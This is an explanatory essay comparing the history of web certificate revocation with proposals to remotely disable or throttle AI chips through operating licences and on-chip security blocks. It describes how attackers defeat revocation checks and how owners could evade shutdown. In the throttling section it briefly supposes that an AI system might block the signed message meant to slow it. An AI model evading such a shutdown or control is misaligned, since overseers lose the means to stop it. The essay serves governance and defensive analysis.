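# What certificate revocation failures teach about remotely disabling AI hardware

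## What is certificate revocation, and why compare it with switching off AI chips?

Certificate revocation means cancelling a digital certificate before it expires. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website, company or device. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real site from a copy. Organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) issue and sign certificates, and revoke them when something has gone wrong.

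Attempts to make certificate revocation work on the internet go back about thirty years and have had mixed success. Some AI governance researchers want a central authority to have a similar power over the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A chip would stop if the authority ordered it to or withheld approval. Knowing what certificate revocation does and where it is weak helps in judging whether such a switch could work.

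### Keys, signatures and certificates

The cryptographic keys that matter here come in linked pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature for a message. The signature is a string of digits that depends on the key and on every character of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail.

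A valid signature proves that the sender holds a particular private key, but not who the sender is, since an impostor can generate a pair of keys as easily as a bank can. A certificate addresses this by linking a public key to a name, and a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate to vouch for the link.

The example throughout is a small test website belonging to the network researcher Geoff Huston. For APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), he obtained a certificate for the site just so he could revoke it and see what browsers would do. (APNIC is the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.) The certificate contains the site's name, its public key, a serial number, start and end dates (21 April and 20 July 2026), and an address where the CA publishes its revocations. The CA's signature covers all of it.

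Huston's CA was Let's Encrypt, which issues more certificates than any other. A CA is supposed to check an applicant before it signs, but for the most basic kind of certificate it doesn't check whether the site is honest. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues, 2024) explains that the applicant only has to prove control of the domain name, either through an automated procedure or by e-mail or phone.

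The browser needs Let's Encrypt's public key to check Let's Encrypt's signature, which is the original problem one level up. The solution is a chain of certificates. Let's Encrypt signed Huston's certificate with an intermediate key called E8. E8 has its own certificate, which according to Let's Encrypt is signed with a root key, ISRG Root X2. (An older root, ISRG Root X1, has also signed it, to support older devices.) The chain ends there because the maker of the browser or operating system has already put the root's public key on the user's device. The process by which such a company decides which CAs its software will trust is called its root programme. Trust in the chain therefore depends on the company's judgement about another organisation, and the signatures only extend that trust to the certificates below the root. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and does its daily signing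 with the intermediates, so that a break-in at the signing servers would not expose a root key.

When somebody visits the site, the site sends its certificate and the intermediate's. The browser checks the name, the dates, and each signature up to a root it already holds. The site also signs fresh data with its private key, to show that it has the key and hasn't just copied a public certificate.

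The CA takes no part in any of this. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) treat that as an advantage in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the technical standard for web certificates. Since anyone can check a certificate's signature and dates independently, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage. That advantage also makes revocation hard, because the CA is absent when someone relies on its signature and cannot alter the copies.

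### Why a certificate may have to end early

The most urgent reason to revoke a certificate is a stolen private key. In April 2014 a bug called Heartbleed turned up in OpenSSL, encryption software used by many websites. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, including private keys. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by Google engineer Adam Langley on his personal blog, ImperialViolet, explains that site operators who feared their key had been stolen could make a new key and get a new certificate for it, but the old certificate remained valid, so a thief could keep using the old key to impersonate the site.

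Operators in that position often can't tell whether a theft took place, and the rules don't require them to. The CA/Browser Forum (2018), a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, defines a key as compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or merely had access to it.

CAs can also issue certificates to the wrong person, either by mistake or because attackers trick them or break into them. This can harm sites that never used that CA because, as Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues point out, CAs face no general restriction on the domain names for which they may issue certificates. A browser has no definitive way to tell whether the site's owner requested the certificate.

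Some reasons for revoking a certificate involve no wrongdoing. For example, a company that sells its domain name may still hold a working key and certificate for a site that now belongs to someone else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a revocation category for holders who no longer own all the names in a certificate or are closing their website.

Expiry would eventually deal with all of these cases, but it can take too long. Certificates typically lasted a year or two in 2011. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limit certificates issued since March 2026 to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Huston remarks that attackers now carry out a compromise in minutes, so even 47 days is a long time to leave a stolen key usable.

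### Checking against a list

The older of the two classic methods is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. At regular intervals the CA publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked that have not yet expired. (A large CA may split the list into several.) A browser that wanted to check Huston's site this way would proceed as follows:

1. Read the address of the CRL in the site's certificate.
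2. Download the list.
3. Check the CA's signature on the list, so that nobody can slip in a doctored version.
4. Check the list's dates, to make sure that it is current.
5. Look for the certificate's serial number. If the number is there, refuse the connection.

On 22 April 2026, the revocation list that covered Huston's site contained 1,562 serial numbers, but a visitor to the site would have needed only one. Browsers have mostly not checked these lists, because downloading and searching a whole list while the user waits for a page takes too long.

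The method also has two built-in delays. First, the CA has to add the revoked certificate to its next list, which can take up to an hour at Let's Encrypt (McPherrin, 2026, *The difficulty of making sure your website is broken*). Then everyone who holds an older copy of the list has to replace it. The list of 22 April carried a next-update date of 1 May, so the rules allowed a browser that had just downloaded it to keep using it for nine days. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in the standard that revocation by CRL works no faster than the schedule on which CAs issue the lists.

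Revocation by this route is meant to be permanent. A CA could in principle make the certificate valid again by deleting the entry, since the certificate itself never changed, but APNIC calls that a terrible idea that CAs must never attempt. A CA that has revoked a certificate in error issues a new one.

### Asking about one certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol, OCSP, replaces the long list with a single query. Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, lay down the exchange:

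1. The browser sends the certificate's serial number, and an identifier for its issuer, to a server that the CA runs or has authorised.
2. The server returns a signed reply with one of three values: good, revoked or unknown. The reply also carries the time at which the status was correct and, usually, the time by which newer information will be available.
3. The browser checks that the reply concerns the right certificate, that the signature is valid, that the signer has the authority to reply, and that the reply is recent enough.
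4. If the status is good, the connection goes ahead. If it is revoked, the browser refuses.

At a minimum, a reply of "good" means that the CA has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number. It does not necessarily show that the CA ever issued one. The reply may also be days old, because the standard allows servers to prepare replies in advance. An OCSP reply from Let's Encrypt that Huston reproduces was valid for seven days, so a "good" reply from the day before a theft would still have passed the check several days after the theft.

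The standard allows a server that can't give a proper reply to return an unsigned error message, such as "try later". Anyone who controls the network between the browser and the CA can forge such a message or drop the query.

OCSP is being phased out. On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. The main reason was privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), because each query tells the CA which site a particular internet address is visiting. Industry rules have made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory since March 2024. Browser makers increasingly collect the CRLs themselves and send users a condensed version in advance, called a pushed revocation list, so that the browser can check a certificate without contacting anyone.

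### When no answer comes

Both classic methods depend on an answer from the CA's servers, which doesn't always arrive. The server may be down, hotel Wi-Fi may block the query, or an attacker may have cut it off. The browser cannot distinguish between these cases. A browser that proceeds without an answer is using soft-fail, while one that refuses to proceed until it gets an answer is using hard-fail.

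The OCSP standard is hard-fail, meaning that the client suspends acceptance of a certificate until a reply arrives. Browsers instead adopted soft-fail, accepting the certificate if no reply comes, mainly because refusing every unanswered check would have broken too many legitimate connections. Langley thought soft-fail was useless against an attacker able to block the query and compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for reforming web certificates, repeats the line.

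### The comparison with AI chips

The chip proposals resemble certificate revocation. A chip might run only while it holds an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission from a licensing authority, or it might run until it receives a stop order. In both designs, a distant authority has to withdraw permission from devices it does not hold, as a CA does when it revokes a certificate. The authority can sign any message, but it depends on other people's hardware to receive the message and act on it, over a network that may be down or controlled by an adversary.

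The record of certificate revocation can show how such systems fail in practice, with professional operators and real attackers involved, and a chip designer can check whether a new design has the same weaknesses. It can't show how often a chip system would fail. If browsers miss some share of revoked certificates, the same share of chips wouldn't necessarily keep running after a stop order. Revocation protects the person using the browser, who would normally want the check to work, while the owner of a chip under a stop order may badly want it to fail. However, a certificate authority has no control over how browsers behave, whereas a chip maker designs the device that does the checking. The first difference would tend to make failure more likely for chips and the second less likely, but the certificate record doesn't show how large either effect would be.

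Any such mechanism can go wrong in two ways. A chip may keep running after a valid order to stop it (a failed stop), or it may stop because of error, outage, attack or abuse of power (a wrongful stop).

Huston's site is a small example of a failed stop. He revoked the certificate on the morning it was issued, confirmed that its serial number was on Let's Encrypt's revocation list, waited 48 hours and opened the site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. All three accepted the certificate. He thinks this happened because browser makers include only some revocations in their pushed lists and left out his tiny test site, not because of soft-fail. This is only one site, and his Firefox result may not be typical. In a 2026 thread on Let's Encrypt's user forum, *Revoked Test Certs Show "Valid"*, one user found that deliberately revoked test sites opened without a warning in Brave, Edge and Safari, but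 another reported that Firefox did show an error. Let's Encrypt keeps a site with a revoked certificate online so that people can test this themselves. The equivalent for chips would be a data centre that is still training a model two days after the authority ordered it to shut down, even though the order was properly signed and published.

Langley illustrated the wrongful stop with a thought experiment in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). In it, browsers use hard-fail, and Verisign, then a major CA, corrupts its revocation database and needs six hours to rebuild it. Large parts of the secure web would become unreachable worldwide, even though nobody had revoked the sites' certificates and the sites themselves were working. Langley expected that site owners would then reconsider using encryption at all. With soft-fail, hardly anyone would notice the outage, but browsers could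 also accept a stolen key during those six hours without their users noticing.

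## How would an AI chip be switched off from a distance?

An authority that wants to stop an AI chip in somebody else's building has three options. It can send the chip a stop command. It can put the chip on a list of banned chips and rely on others to refuse to deal with it. Or it can issue operating licences that expire, and stop the chip by not renewing its licence. The options differ most when no message gets through, the situation that led browsers to adopt soft-fail. A chip that depends on a stop command then keeps running, while a chip that needs a licence stops when its current one expires.

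### Sending a stop command

The authority would sign an order naming the chip. The chip would check the signature against a public key it already holds, and halt if the signature is valid. Signing the order is no harder than signing a certificate revocation list, but delivering it is harder. The chips an authority would most want to stop include stolen and smuggled ones. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that these may be in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection, and concludes that there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal.

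A chip in a known, legal data centre poses a milder version of the problem. Everything sent to it passes through equipment that the owner runs, so the owner could block a shutdown order just by dropping one kind of message. From outside, a blocked order would look the same as a broken cable. A chip that keeps running when no order arrives has the same weakness that Langley complained of in browsers' soft-fail revocation checks.

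### Publishing a list of banned chips

The list is the method most similar to certificate revocation, and much of what it needs already exists. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, runs an attestation service for its hardware and its own OCSP service. A typical user would be a company renting chips in another firm's data centre that wants proof they are genuine before sending them confidential data. The chip signs a report of its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The company's software then follows the signatures up a chain of certificates and checks with NVIDIA that those certificates are still good. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the same three possible answers as on the web.

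NVIDIA's revocation check is stricter than the web's in one respect. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results record whether the reply repeats a random number from the original query. A reply saved before the revocation would fail that test, whereas browsers could accept OCSP replies several days old.

Like certificate checks on the web, checks on AI chips depend on a live answer about whether a certificate has been revoked. Intel offers a service that can check NVIDIA chips on the customer's own premises, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the status of the certificates. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps a local copy of the status data. This copy has the same weakness as the web's certificate revocation lists (CRLs), since it is only as current as its last update.

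A chip keeps computing after its certificate is revoked. Revocation only warns people who check the certificate, and a company training its own model on its own chips has no reason to check. A list of revoked chips might hurt an owner who rents them out, because customers could refuse to use them, but it wouldn't affect an owner who keeps them for private use.

### Letting a licence run out

With an operating licence, the owner has to obtain a message that keeps the chip running, so blocking the network harms only the owner. The authority revokes the licence by not sending that message. This is like hard-fail checking in browsers, which rejects a certificate when its revocation status can't be confirmed, and it has the same weakness: an outage can stop chips that the authority hasn't revoked.

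*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. Each licence would work on only one chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically.

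CNAS mainly had export controls in mind. An authority could let a chip's licence lapse if it learned that the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the owner refused a legally required inspection of what the chip was doing. If someone found a flaw in the module's software, the firmware check would also force owners to install the corrected version to keep their chips running.

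How strong the module has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and don't care who knows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three settings. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work, with most of the difficulty in the hardening. It also called for some inspections and for a way to track who owns the chips, without which the authority wouldn't know whose licence to withhold.

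### A version in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, took the idea from CNAS and from researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and looked for the simplest version that could work. The result, from April 2024, needs only a firmware update. It goes by the name "offline licensing", because the licence is a small file that somebody can carry to a chip with no network connection. The file states which chip it is for, a licence number and how many clock cycles the chip may run (a clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock). The authority signs it. The chip then works as follows:

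1. On starting up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number and adds the cycles to its meter. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for another.
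4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to looking for a licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days of continuous running on NVIDIA's older A100 chip, which performs 1.41 billion cycles a second.

The allowance counts cycles and has no end date, so an owner who expected trouble could save up licences and keep using them after the authority stopped issuing more. On the web, a "good" OCSP reply stayed valid for a few days at most after a revocation, but the more licences an owner saved, the longer the chip could keep running. Petrie suggests that the authority require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones.

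Memory is another constraint. To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip has to record each one somewhere the owner can't erase. The obvious place is a set of one-way fuses that AI chips already use to block old firmware, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of them may be free. With room for 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. Fewer free fuses would mean longer licences, and so a longer wait before the authority could stop the chip.

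Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that the scheme could reach both new chips and those already sold within a year. NVIDIA's public description of the H100, the data-centre chip it was then selling, implied that it had the necessary features. These include secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection, which blocks superseded versions. But a single flawed signed release could defeat the scheme on every chip that still accepted that release.

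### Thousands of switches on one chip

In the firmware design, a single successful bypass unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some simple but essential piece of the chip's work, such as a switch that routes data left or right. Each is a dead-man's switch, and they all run the same cycle independently:

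1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits, called a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is genuine and matches the block's nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
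5. Every operation the block permits takes one off the allowance.
6. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls. With parts of the chip not working, the overall computation goes wrong.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵ that a nonce matches one the authority has already signed, even after five years of licensing a million chips. The blocks' security doesn't depend on anything outside them, so the owner can carry the messages by any route.

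Hoarding is harder than with files, because nobody can sign a nonce before the block has produced it. An owner could still build up a large allowance by obtaining several licences in quick succession, so the authority would have to ration them. Switching the chip off erases any accumulated allowance.

The circuits are small. Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

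The authority would have to sign about two billion licences a day, or 60 billion a month, by Petrie's calculation, which assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled more than five times as many queries at its peak, so a web service has already managed this volume. But an OCSP server can reuse prepared answers, while the authority would need to produce a fresh signature for every nonce. At 10,000 blocks per chip, the load would be nearly double the Let's Encrypt peak.

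Petrie argues that using so many blocks reverses the usual odds in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Here the attacker would have to defeat block after block without damaging the chip. This is a good argument that the blocks would prevent failed stops, but having so many also makes wrongful stops more likely, because the honest owner needs every block to work. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers of frontier AI typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, a cluster of 100,000 would contain a billion blocks, and if one block in a billion wrongly halted each day, the cluster would lose about one chip a day. Large clusters already lose chips to ordinary faults, so that rate might be tolerable. A design error common to all the blocks would be far worse, because it could stop every chip at once. Petrie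 acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods engineers use to verify other chip components to keep the risk down.

Petrie also suggests putting several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that use no public-key cryptography, so that an attacker who found a weakness in one kind would not get past the others. But each extra kind could also fail and stop the chip.

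### What the 2026 work adds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) grades 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use, as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Built-in off-switches are graded "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disabling gets the same grade on technical grounds but is graded "speculative" on political ones, because many states would object to another country holding the switch. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari expects it to take about four more years after that before enough chips have the mechanism to matter.

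Ansari doubts Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block, which looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who try to disrupt the check or learn from the circuit's power use. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes up space and design effort. The objection seems fair, but the added transistors may take up little of the chip. If each block needed five times as many, 10,000 blocks would still use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors, and a designer could fit fewer blocks. The extra design and testing might be the greater burden.

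Ansari compares spreading the check across the chip with using a single supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters that AI chips already contain. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers designed those counters to find faults and firmware can access them.

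An alternative to switching the chip off is to slow it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani object that a full shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose restricting the chip's fast internal memory instead, because language models depend on moving large amounts of data in and out of it. The design can shrink the usable part of the memory that the chip's processing cores share, delay requests to it, limit how often it replies, or restrict access to the smaller memory inside each core.

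Ma and Forzani tried these controls on a simulated A100 running the main calculations of three language models. Cutting the shared memory to an eighth reduced performance by 80% while the model processed a prompt, but hardly affected it while the model wrote the answer. Delaying memory requests eightfold reduced performance by 80% during writing and had almost no effect during prompt processing. A controller would therefore need to combine the controls to slow both stages. Each control would add about 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer, a tiny amount for such a chip, and would take full effect in well under a millisecond. Six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed far less, though one scientific program also slowed sharply when the memory inside the cores was restricted.

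A slowdown would make a mistaken order less damaging, but it would also make a valid order weaker. A chip that loses 80% of its speed can still finish a job in five times as long, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the loss. Ma and Forzani tested models answering prompts but did not test training. An 80% cut may be enough for their main aim, which is to contain a misbehaving AI system and gain time to investigate it, but it looks mild as a penalty for a company that defies a regulator. Ansari describes a harsher version from RAND, in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance.

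Throttling doesn't solve the delivery problem either. One trigger Ma and Forzani consider is a signed message from a trusted authority, and they accept that an AI system or a hostile person might try to block it. The RAND version avoids this problem because the slowdown begins when the licence expires, so nobody has to deliver an order.

### What exists and what is still a design

Many of the components for remote shutdown are on sale. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and newer Blackwell chips verify their own firmware before the computer can use them, and can prove to a remote user that they are genuine. NVIDIA also runs an OCSP service for hardware, and performance counters are standard.

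NVIDIA restricts unlicensed use of some of its chips, though for commercial reasons and only in software. The *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* covers products that let several users share a graphics chip, along with some uses of whole chips. A machine that fails to get a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on its chips, slow down. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. Customers can get licences from NVIDIA's cloud or, according to the manual for NVIDIA's licence system, from a disconnected server on their own premises, where staff load the licences by hand.

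So issuing expiring licences to large numbers of machines is familiar work. But NVIDIA's enforcement is much gentler than anything in Petrie's designs. The countdown begins when the machine starts up, so a restart would presumably give an unlicensed user another 20 minutes at full speed, whereas Petrie's blocks start with no allowance. For some products, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone, which a vendor can accept when most customers intend to pay.

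O'Gara and colleagues cite another commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which kept some features of Intel's server processors locked until the customer bought a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had complained that customers had to pay again to use circuits they already owned. Intel On Demand's failure was one of marketing and doesn't undermine the technical idea, but it does suggest that chip buyers resent locks even when only money is at stake.

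Nobody has combined these parts into a chip that stops when a public authority withholds approval. Petrie's security blocks exist only on paper, and the memory controls have only been simulated. No regulator issues operating licences for AI chips. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published by Axios in September 2026, still describes the CNAS licence as a proposal whose underlying technology needs hardening.

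### How a chip licence differs from a web certificate

A browser checks for revoked certificates to protect its own user from an impostor, who normally has no control over the browser. With an operating licence, the device that checks the licence belongs to the party the authority wants to stop. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has traditionally protected users' secrets from outsiders, and that here the users themselves may be the attackers. An owner has physical access to the chip and could try to alter its circuits, and today's commercial chips have little protection against this.

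This is why the licence designs can't copy soft-fail. If a chip kept running without a licence, its owner could escape control simply by unplugging the network cable.

An authority that licensed chips would deal with far fewer parties than a CA does. It might have a few hundred or a few thousand owners to deal with, since large companies hold most of the hardware, and it could know them by name. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that, in the simplest arrangement, an owner could apply for licences by e-mail. No CA could sort out a mistaken revocation by telephoning everyone whose browser had rejected the site. But a mistake about chips could be much more expensive for each person it affected.

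| | Web certificate | Chip operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The visitor's browser | The chip, in its owner's building |
| Who gains by evading the check | An impostor, who normally doesn't control the browser | The chip's owner, who controls its power, its network connection and physical access to it |
| How many devices check | Billions of phones and computers | About a million chips in Petrie's calculation; more than 100,000 for one frontier developer, according to O’Gara and colleagues |
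| What a wrongful stop costs | Visitors can't open a site that is working properly; if a large CA fails under hard-fail, they lose many sites at once | The owner loses computing time, a training run may halt, and services that depend on the chips may go down |

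## Why did browsers accept revoked certificates?

Browsers accepted revoked certificates because many never checked for revocation, and most of those that did check accepted the certificate if they got no response. Browser makers mostly chose this behaviour, and had good reasons, but it meant an attacker could defeat the check by blocking the response.

### How soft-fail became the default

OCSP became a standard in 1999, but browsers were slow to use it. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Internet Explorer enabled it by default in 2006, Firefox and Chrome in 2008, and Apple in 2011. Until then, the CAs' OCSP servers had received few queries, and the CAs had spent little on them. When the queries came, the servers often performed badly, and browser makers decided to ignore the failures.

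Revocation checks could also fail when the CA's servers were working. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi often blocks everything except a login page until the guest signs in or pays. A hard-fail browser would try to check the login page's certificate with the CA, get no answer because the network blocks the CA's servers, and refuse to show the page, so the guest could never log in. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, an article for the internet monitoring firm Netcraft, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Hotels could solve it by letting the queries through, or websites could use "stapling", in which a site fetches a signed OCSP reply about its own certificate and sends it to each visitor. Mutton didn't expect either solution to spread quickly.

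The checks were also slow, and users had to wait for them before the page loaded. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley put the median time for a successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, so some checks must have taken far longer. OCSP later became faster, but according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, it still added a median delay of 100 milliseconds in Firefox. As Firefox moved 80% of its checks to a pushed revocation list, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds.

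Langley also worried about deliberate attacks. If every browser used hard-fail, anyone who flooded one CA's OCSP servers could take down all the sites that relied on that CA. Those servers would become targets, and it wasn't clear that the CAs could afford to defend them. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, thought this fear exaggerated, because OCSP replies are easy to copy and CAs could spread them over the large delivery networks that already carry much of the web. CAs did so, but came to depend on very few networks. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that Akamai alone served 62% of all revocation responses.

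Failed revocation checks never became rare. A commenter on denschub's bug report *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*, on Mozilla's public tracker, says about 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors. Revoked certificates are much rarer. In *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, Schanck (2025) counted over 8 million revoked certificates and over 900 million valid ones in November 2024. If network errors affected both kinds equally, about 99 of every 100 unanswered checks would concern a good certificate, and a hard-fail browser, which rejects a certificate when its check goes unanswered, would block a genuine site each time. Customers weren't asking for hard-fail browsers, and Ristić remarks that we don't really hear about attacks with stolen keys and certificates.

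### Why Langley thought the check was useless

Attackers can cause network errors deliberately, which undermines that calculation. Langley agreed that browsers had to use soft-fail, but argued in 2014 that it made the check pointless. To misuse a revoked certificate, a thief who has stolen a bank's key must also get between the customer and the bank, so that the customer's browser connects to the thief's machine. Langley then asks whether someone in that position could also stop the browser from learning about the revocation.

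Most often, the attacker is near the user, perhaps running a fake Wi-Fi access point or working at the user's internet provider. All the user's traffic, including the OCSP query, passes through equipment the attacker controls. The attacker drops the query, and the browser accepts the certificate.

A state can block revocation checks without being near the user. If it controls the cables into a country, it can block access to the certificate authority's servers as easily as it can impersonate a website. Langley's example is Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook.

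An attacker near the website, or one who has persuaded a domain registrar to point the site's name at a different machine, receives the site's traffic but can't interfere with the visitor's query to the CA. ImperialViolet describes two ways such an attacker can still get around revocation. The attacker can save a "good" OCSP reply from before the revocation and staple it to the stolen certificate. The reply stays valid for days, which is generally longer than owners take to notice and recover a hijacked domain name. Alternatively, the attacker can apply for a new certificate. The CA tests whether the applicant controls the site, and at that moment the attacker does. If the real owner gets the new certificate revoked, the attacker can apply to other CAs.

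Later measurements support the point about stapling. *Revocation Speedrun* (2023) reports how browsers and other clients treated fraudulent certificates in tests from 2022 and 2023. Of the clients that checked for revocation, 35% would accept a revoked certificate if the attacker used stapling.

*Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the small software company GRC, argues that some attackers can't get into a position to block the check, and that soft-fail stops them. But an attacker who can't intercept any traffic can't use a stolen certificate either, which weakens the objection. Mutton gives a better counterexample, in which a CA revokes a certificate for a deceptive name such as paypol.com. Whoever runs that site doesn't need to intercept anything, because the visitor only has to misread the address, so the visitor's query reaches the CA and the check works.

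Mutton also pointed out that a browser might have downloaded a certificate revocation list on a safe home network and would still have it when the user connected to a hostile one. GRC made a similar argument. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP and so seldom downloaded the lists. The Windows component that handled certificates would fetch a list only after storing 50 OCSP replies for the same issuer. Even then, the part it fetched probably wouldn't cover the site under attack, because CAs had split their lists to save bandwidth.

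Langley's argument has held up well for the attacks it covers. Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, who propose a better system in *Let's Revoke*, also treat blocking the check as trivial for an attacker who is already intercepting traffic.

### What browsers did when researchers tested them

Liu and colleagues measured how many certificates CAs had revoked and whether browsers would detect the revocations. To count revocations, they identified about five million valid website certificates in 74 scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses, made between October 2013 and March 2015. They also downloaded the CAs' revocation lists every day for six months.

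CAs had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly after Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share was a little over 1%, close to what Schanck's figures imply for 2024. Most sites had stopped using their revoked certificates, as they should, so around 0.6% of the certificates still in use were revoked.

To test browsers, Liu and colleagues set up their own CA, made the test machines trust it, and built 244 test cases. The cases varied in the length of the certificate chain, which certificate was revoked, and how the revocation was published. In some, the revocation information was unavailable, for example because the CA's server didn't respond or its domain name didn't exist. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

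No browser passed every test on its default settings. Chrome 44 on a Mac sent revocation queries only for "extended validation" certificates, which CAs issue after a more thorough identity check. Firefox 40 queried the status of an ordinary site's own certificate but not of the intermediate certificates above it. When a query about a site's own certificate went unanswered, only Internet Explorer 11 consistently refused to connect; version 10 asked the user what to do.

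None of the mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked. The Android browsers asked sites for a stapled reply but ignored it, even when the reply was "revoked". Liu and colleagues believed that the makers of mobile browsers had chosen to skip the checks to reduce users' data usage. For desktop browsers, the researchers couldn't tell which missing checks were deliberate and which were bugs.

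Some of these failures were certainly caused by bugs. In 2014, Mutton described a fault in Chrome on Linux. The browser checked an extended-validation certificate, received the response "revoked", and opened the site anyway, removing only the green bar that marked such certificates. Netcraft had reported the fault in August 2013, but Google classed it as low severity and had not fixed it eight months later. Similarly, faulty firmware in a chip could fail to act on a validly signed stop order, even without any interference from the owner.

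These results describe browsers that few people still use, but later tests found the same pattern. *Revocation Speedrun* found that about 83% of the clients it observed in 2022 and 2023 ignored revocation completely. If the 35% of clients that stapling could fool are a share of the remaining 17%, only about 11% of all clients would have both checked and resisted that trick. Every browser the paper studied used soft-fail, so an attacker able to block the query could have got past those clients too. GRC runs the *Security Certificate Revocation Awareness Test*, a website with a deliberately revoked certificate, and found that as of August 2024 only Firefox and Vivaldi sent OCSP queries by default when a site supplied no stapled reply.

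Since then the query has largely gone. Let's Encrypt has closed its OCSP service, and Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for the most basic kind of certificate. APNIC's April 2026 table of browser behaviour still lists Firefox as using OCSP, which looks out of date. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes soft-fail as the norm for OCSP in most browsers, but fewer connections now depend on it. When a browser accepts a revoked certificate today, it is more likely because its pushed list omits that certificate than because an OCSP query failed. Huston thinks such an omission is why browsers accepted the certificate on his test site.

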